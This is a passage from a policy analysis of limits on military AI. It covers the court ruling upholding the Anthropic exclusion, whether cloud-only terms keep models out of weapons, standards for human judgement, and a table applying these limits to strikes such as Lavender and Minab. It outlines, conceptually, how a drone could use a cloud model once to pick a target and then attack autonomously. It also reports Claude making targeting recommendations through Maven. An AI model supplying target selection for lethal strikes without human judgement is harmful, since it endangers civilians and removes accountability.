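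On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion two to one under a broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and that the majority did not think the law required a bad motive. The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

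The rulings put suppliers in a difficult position. A limit that is only in the contract is hard to enforce, as Anthropic's was. Customers would find it much harder to ignore a limit trained into the model, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading, such a limit can be grounds for excluding the supplier. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October brief in which seventeen former officials made a similar point, arguing that companies would be less willing to build in safeguards.

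On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, so the exclusion stands.

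#### Does the cloud keep a model out of weapons?

The claim is right about a drone that has to find its target after losing its link, but a weapon may need the remote model only once. Suppose a drone two kilometres from a road sends back a picture while its link still works. A model in a data centre picks one of five vehicles and returns the answer half a second later. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved about seven metres by then, and a small tracker on the drone could follow it over that distance. The drone locks on, the link fails, and the drone finishes the attack by itself. No person chose the vehicle, so the drone and the data centre together would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though the large model never left the cloud. No army is publicly known to have used a language model this way, but each part of the arrangement exists.

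Target nomination is the larger problem. Maven already runs on office computers with good connections, and according to Heidy Khlaaf, Claude made targeting recommendations through it. Keeping a model in the cloud doesn't prevent this, because the work already happens there. Anthropic's stricter terms seem to have allowed it too. Under a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, a model could have helped staff nominate all 1,000 of the first day's targets in Iran, as long as people approved them.

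The supplier does not necessarily monitor a model that runs in the cloud. Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not see into, whereas OpenAI says it runs its own safety software. Oversight depends more on who can read the logs and stop the model than on whether the chip is in a drone or a data centre.

A company's terms also bind only customers who need its models. The image recogniser on a loitering munition is a small model that an army can train itself, and some of Russia's guidance systems run on a hobbyist's computer. Presidential Memorandum 11 directs the Pentagon to adapt open-source AI, which the Pentagon can run anywhere without asking the developer. Cloud-only terms may keep one company's best model off a drone, but they are a poor substitute for a rule about what armies do.

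### The human decision

US policy sets a standard for people as well as a review for weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the standard flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting.

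Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require one, so a commander with an approved weapon could change the practice without violating the directive. The former official writing in War on the Rocks would drop the word "loop" because it falsely suggests that somebody is in continuous control.

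British policy is similar. In a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits people set beforehand. The munition over the valley might pass the British test, since planners chose its area, time and target profile, and it might also pass the American one.

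These standards apply to a rifle, a Harpy and a list of targets from Maven, and they won't become obsolete when engineers invent a new kind of weapon. They also concern the people who can be held responsible for an attack. Of the four limits, only a standard for judgement clearly covers the analyst who approved the house as a target.

Limits on the human decision are hard for outsiders to verify. The word "appropriate" sets no standard that an inspector can measure, and a file may not show whether someone spent 20 seconds looking at a name or an hour reviewing the evidence. A rule would be easier to check if it required the person who approves a target to consult at least one source that the software did not use, and to record what that source showed. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes is also easy to check, though it would catch fewer mistakes.

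A recent audit gives some evidence that military AI projects follow non-binding standards unevenly. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI in a memo, which called for monitoring and testing but did not have the force of an instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after troops received it.

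Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The office that helps to teach these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The auditors reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

The Pentagon is hurrying to field more of these weapons. In September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its organisers want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and must nominate a commander by 7 January. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Somebody will have to decide what human judgement means for each system, and three people cannot teach that to the whole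 department.

### Which strikes would each limit cover?

The table applies the four kinds of limit to strikes and weapons described earlier, assuming that each limit had bound the armed force involved. The software column uses Bondar and Mande's definition rather than their broader statement about anything that can lead to a kill.

| Case | ICRC's limits on weapons | Wider definition that includes software | Cloud-only terms | Standard for human judgement |
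|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at a missile | Allowed, with restrictions | Already counts as an autonomous weapon | No effect, since it has no trained model | Probably met by a crew that chooses when to use automatic mode |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | Prohibited if they targeted soldiers | Already count as autonomous weapons | No effect on a small on-board model | Doubtful, since people chose only an area |
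| Zaporizhzhia Molniya | Restricted if it chose the object itself; use near civilians would be a breach | No change | No effect on a small on-board model | Unclear, since people chose the petrol station |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | Not covered | Not covered while people approve each target | No effect on work done in a data centre | Covered, and 20 seconds looks inadequate |
| School in Minab | Not covered | Not covered while people approve each target | No effect | Covered, and staff relied on old data |

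The first three cases show why a treaty on weapons would still be useful. The quadcopters and the Molniya attacked without anyone approving the specific target, and a standard as loose as "appropriate" judgement might have permitted both. A ban on targeting people would make it much clearer to a commander what is allowed.

Lavender and Minab involved far more deaths, and neither the ICRC's proposals nor Bondar and Mande's definition would have applied to them. Extending the definition to all decision support would at least have put the software through a review. In Minab, however, the main fault was an old database entry, so a review that tested Maven with accurate data might have found nothing wrong.

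The existing duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applied in Minab, and a UN mission found that US forces had not met it. A standard for human judgement would have applied too, but another general standard would probably have made little difference. A specific requirement to compare each target with a recent satellite picture might have saved the school, if Central Command had kept enough people to do it.
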